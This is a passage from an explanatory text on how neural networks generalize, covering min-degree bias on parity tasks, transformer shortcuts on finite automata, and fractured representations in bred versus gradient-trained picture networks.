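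They prove that training approaches this function in random features models, which have fixed random hidden weights and a trainable output layer. The result requires a very wide network, many input bits and a rule that depends on only a few of them. Each random neuron's output contains only a small component of any product of k bits, so the output layer needs a squared weight size that grows like n^k to express the product, where n is the number of input bits. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest output weights, which is the one of low degree. They also prove similar results for linear networks, but only in the simplest case, where one input bit never changes during training.

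In experiments with 15 bits, transformers also ended up close to the min-degree interpolator. Ordinary networks with four hidden layers learned a mixture that kept some weight on the true product. The preference for low degree is not universal. On a four-bit parity with one bit fixed during training, a transformer nearly recovered the full product with no other input bits, but lost it when the researchers added a few irrelevant ones. Transformers that process their input strictly from left to right, without separate information about position, kept about half of the true product for some placements of the bits.

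The theorem also has an exception. Abbe and colleagues note that with squared activation, single bits have no advantage over products of two. Tian's networks use squared activation, so the bias towards degree one that spoils the example above needn't arise in them.

Scattered blanks also leave more information than a missing region. When Power and colleagues withheld half of a table, each number still appeared in many visible cells. If every cell with 4 as the first number were missing, the two-layer network would have no data about that input. The gradient for that input's weights would be zero, so they would stay at their random starting values or shrink to zero under weight decay. However long it trained, the network could fill that row correctly only by luck.

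Longer inputs create a missing region of this kind. Abbe and colleagues trained networks on the parity of 15 bits but limited the number of −1's in the training inputs. The lower the limit, the less the networks learned of the full product. In theory, if training inputs have at most ten −1's, the min-degree interpolator has a mean squared error of more than a million on the test inputs. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that when training inputs vary only in their first few positions, the min-degree interpolator does not use any later positions, so it fails whenever the rule depends on them.

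The same bias can help with parity if the examples come in the right order. Abbe and colleagues first trained a network on inputs with at most one −1, then at most two, and so on. At each stage the low-degree solution involves the secret bits, so the network learns which bits matter before it has to compute their full product. Trained this way, the network learned a parity of 30 bits, which it didn't learn from up to 100,000 examples in ordinary order.

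They also tried adding a symmetry by penalising a transformer whenever reordering the input bits changed its output. The target was a sum of three-bit products arranged around a circle. The error on unseen inputs fell from 8.14 to 0.95. The penalty covered every reordering, but only rotations and reflections of the circle leave the target unchanged, so some of the remaining error may come from imposing too much symmetry.

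### Counting instead of keeping track

A transformer that reads a long sequence can also learn a method that works only for typical sequences. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* using finite automata, machines that have a fixed set of states and change state with every symbol they read. A light switch is one example. Each press flips it, so its state depends on whether the number of presses is odd or even (its parity).

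The direct method is to update the state one symbol at a time. A transformer with only a few layers can't perform 100 updates in succession, so it has to find a shortcut, which Liu and colleagues define as a solution with far fewer layers than the sequence has symbols. For the switch, one layer can count all the presses at once and then work out whether the total is odd. A shortcut can be exact for any fixed length. Liu and colleagues prove that every finite automaton has one whose number of layers grows only logarithmically with the length.

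In one study, researchers trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was right more than 99 per cent of the time on new sequences of the same kind. Individual runs were unstable, and some lost accuracy with further training.

The errors appeared on unusual sequences. If each symbol is a press with probability one half, 100 symbols contain about 50 presses, and a million training sequences will almost certainly include none with 80 or more. A network that counts the presses first must then classify 80 as even or odd without having trained on that count. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they changed the share of presses and when they used longer sequences. An LSTM remained perfect in both tests.

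The LSTM succeeds here but fails on aⁿbⁿ because a switch has only two states. At each step, the network can push its memory firmly towards one of two values, which removes small errors. It can't correct a counter this way because a count has no upper limit.

Transformers could also learn the step-by-step method. When Liu and colleagues had them write down each state and favour recent symbols, the models stayed accurate on unusual and longer sequences. As with parity, intermediate answers changed which rule the network learned, but they also required many more steps at run time.

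Some automata also lack the commutativity of modular addition, which lets a network count how often each symbol occurs and ignore the positions. Order matters when combining shuffles of five objects. If two classes of computation are different, as most theorists think, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, limited precision and moderate width can combine arbitrarily long sequences of these shuffles. In the experiments, non-commutative groups needed deeper networks. The networks that learned S5 in earlier sections had an easier task because they combined only two shuffles at a time and were trained on a large part of the table.

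Transformers also sometimes found no good solution for S5 when the researchers hid most of the intermediate-state labels during training, while LSTMs were hardly affected.

### The same picture from different parts

A network can give the right output for every input without having parts that match the structure of the task. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that conventional training normally produces such networks. They call a representation fractured if it stores one regularity in several separate pieces, and entangled if changing one piece disturbs features that should be independent.

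The evidence comes from small networks that draw pictures. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. On the website Picbreeder, people bred these networks by choosing pictures they liked, and software mutated the networks that drew them. One line of breeding produced a picture of a nearly symmetric skull.

Kumar and colleagues converted the bred skull network into ordinary layers. They then gave the same layers random weights and trained them with stochastic gradient descent on every pixel until the two skulls looked identical. Left-right symmetry appears early in the bred network, and later neurons build on it. In the trained network, it appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns.

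The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, some of these changes altered the height of the mouth or closed one eye. In the trained network, every change distorted the skull without any recognisable meaning. They found the same contrast in two other pictures, in networks with ReLU neurons, and when they changed many weights together in case the structure was spread across them.

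The comparison doesn't isolate gradient descent as the cause. People on Picbreeder continued only the lineages that kept producing interesting variations, which favours networks whose weights have orderly effects. Training a network to match a finished picture doesn't favour such networks. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that evolution towards a single fixed target can produce the same disorder, and that other uses of gradient descent might avoid it.

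In modular addition, the closest thing to a fractured solution is a lookup table, and Tian's trained networks did not end up with one. A likely reason is that the shift symmetry of addition is exact and relates every cell of the table to every other. The skull is only roughly symmetric, so a network that draws one side by copying the other must also store the differences.

The evidence of fracture is weaker for large language models. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but answered ten instead of nine for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. It gave the same answers in all three trials of each question. This suggests that the model didn't use one general procedure for adding, much like the bag of heuristics that researchers later described in other language models. But this is only one pair of questions, put to a model from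 2020. Kumar and colleagues add that such errors can disappear in larger models without the internal structure improving, so correct answers alone can't refute their hypothesis.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in terms of symmetry. Many representations produce the same outputs on observed data, but only some of them also give the same predictions when someone intervenes in the process behind the data, which makes fracture possible. For the skull, more data of the same kind can't rule out the representations that differ under intervention, since training already covered every pixel.
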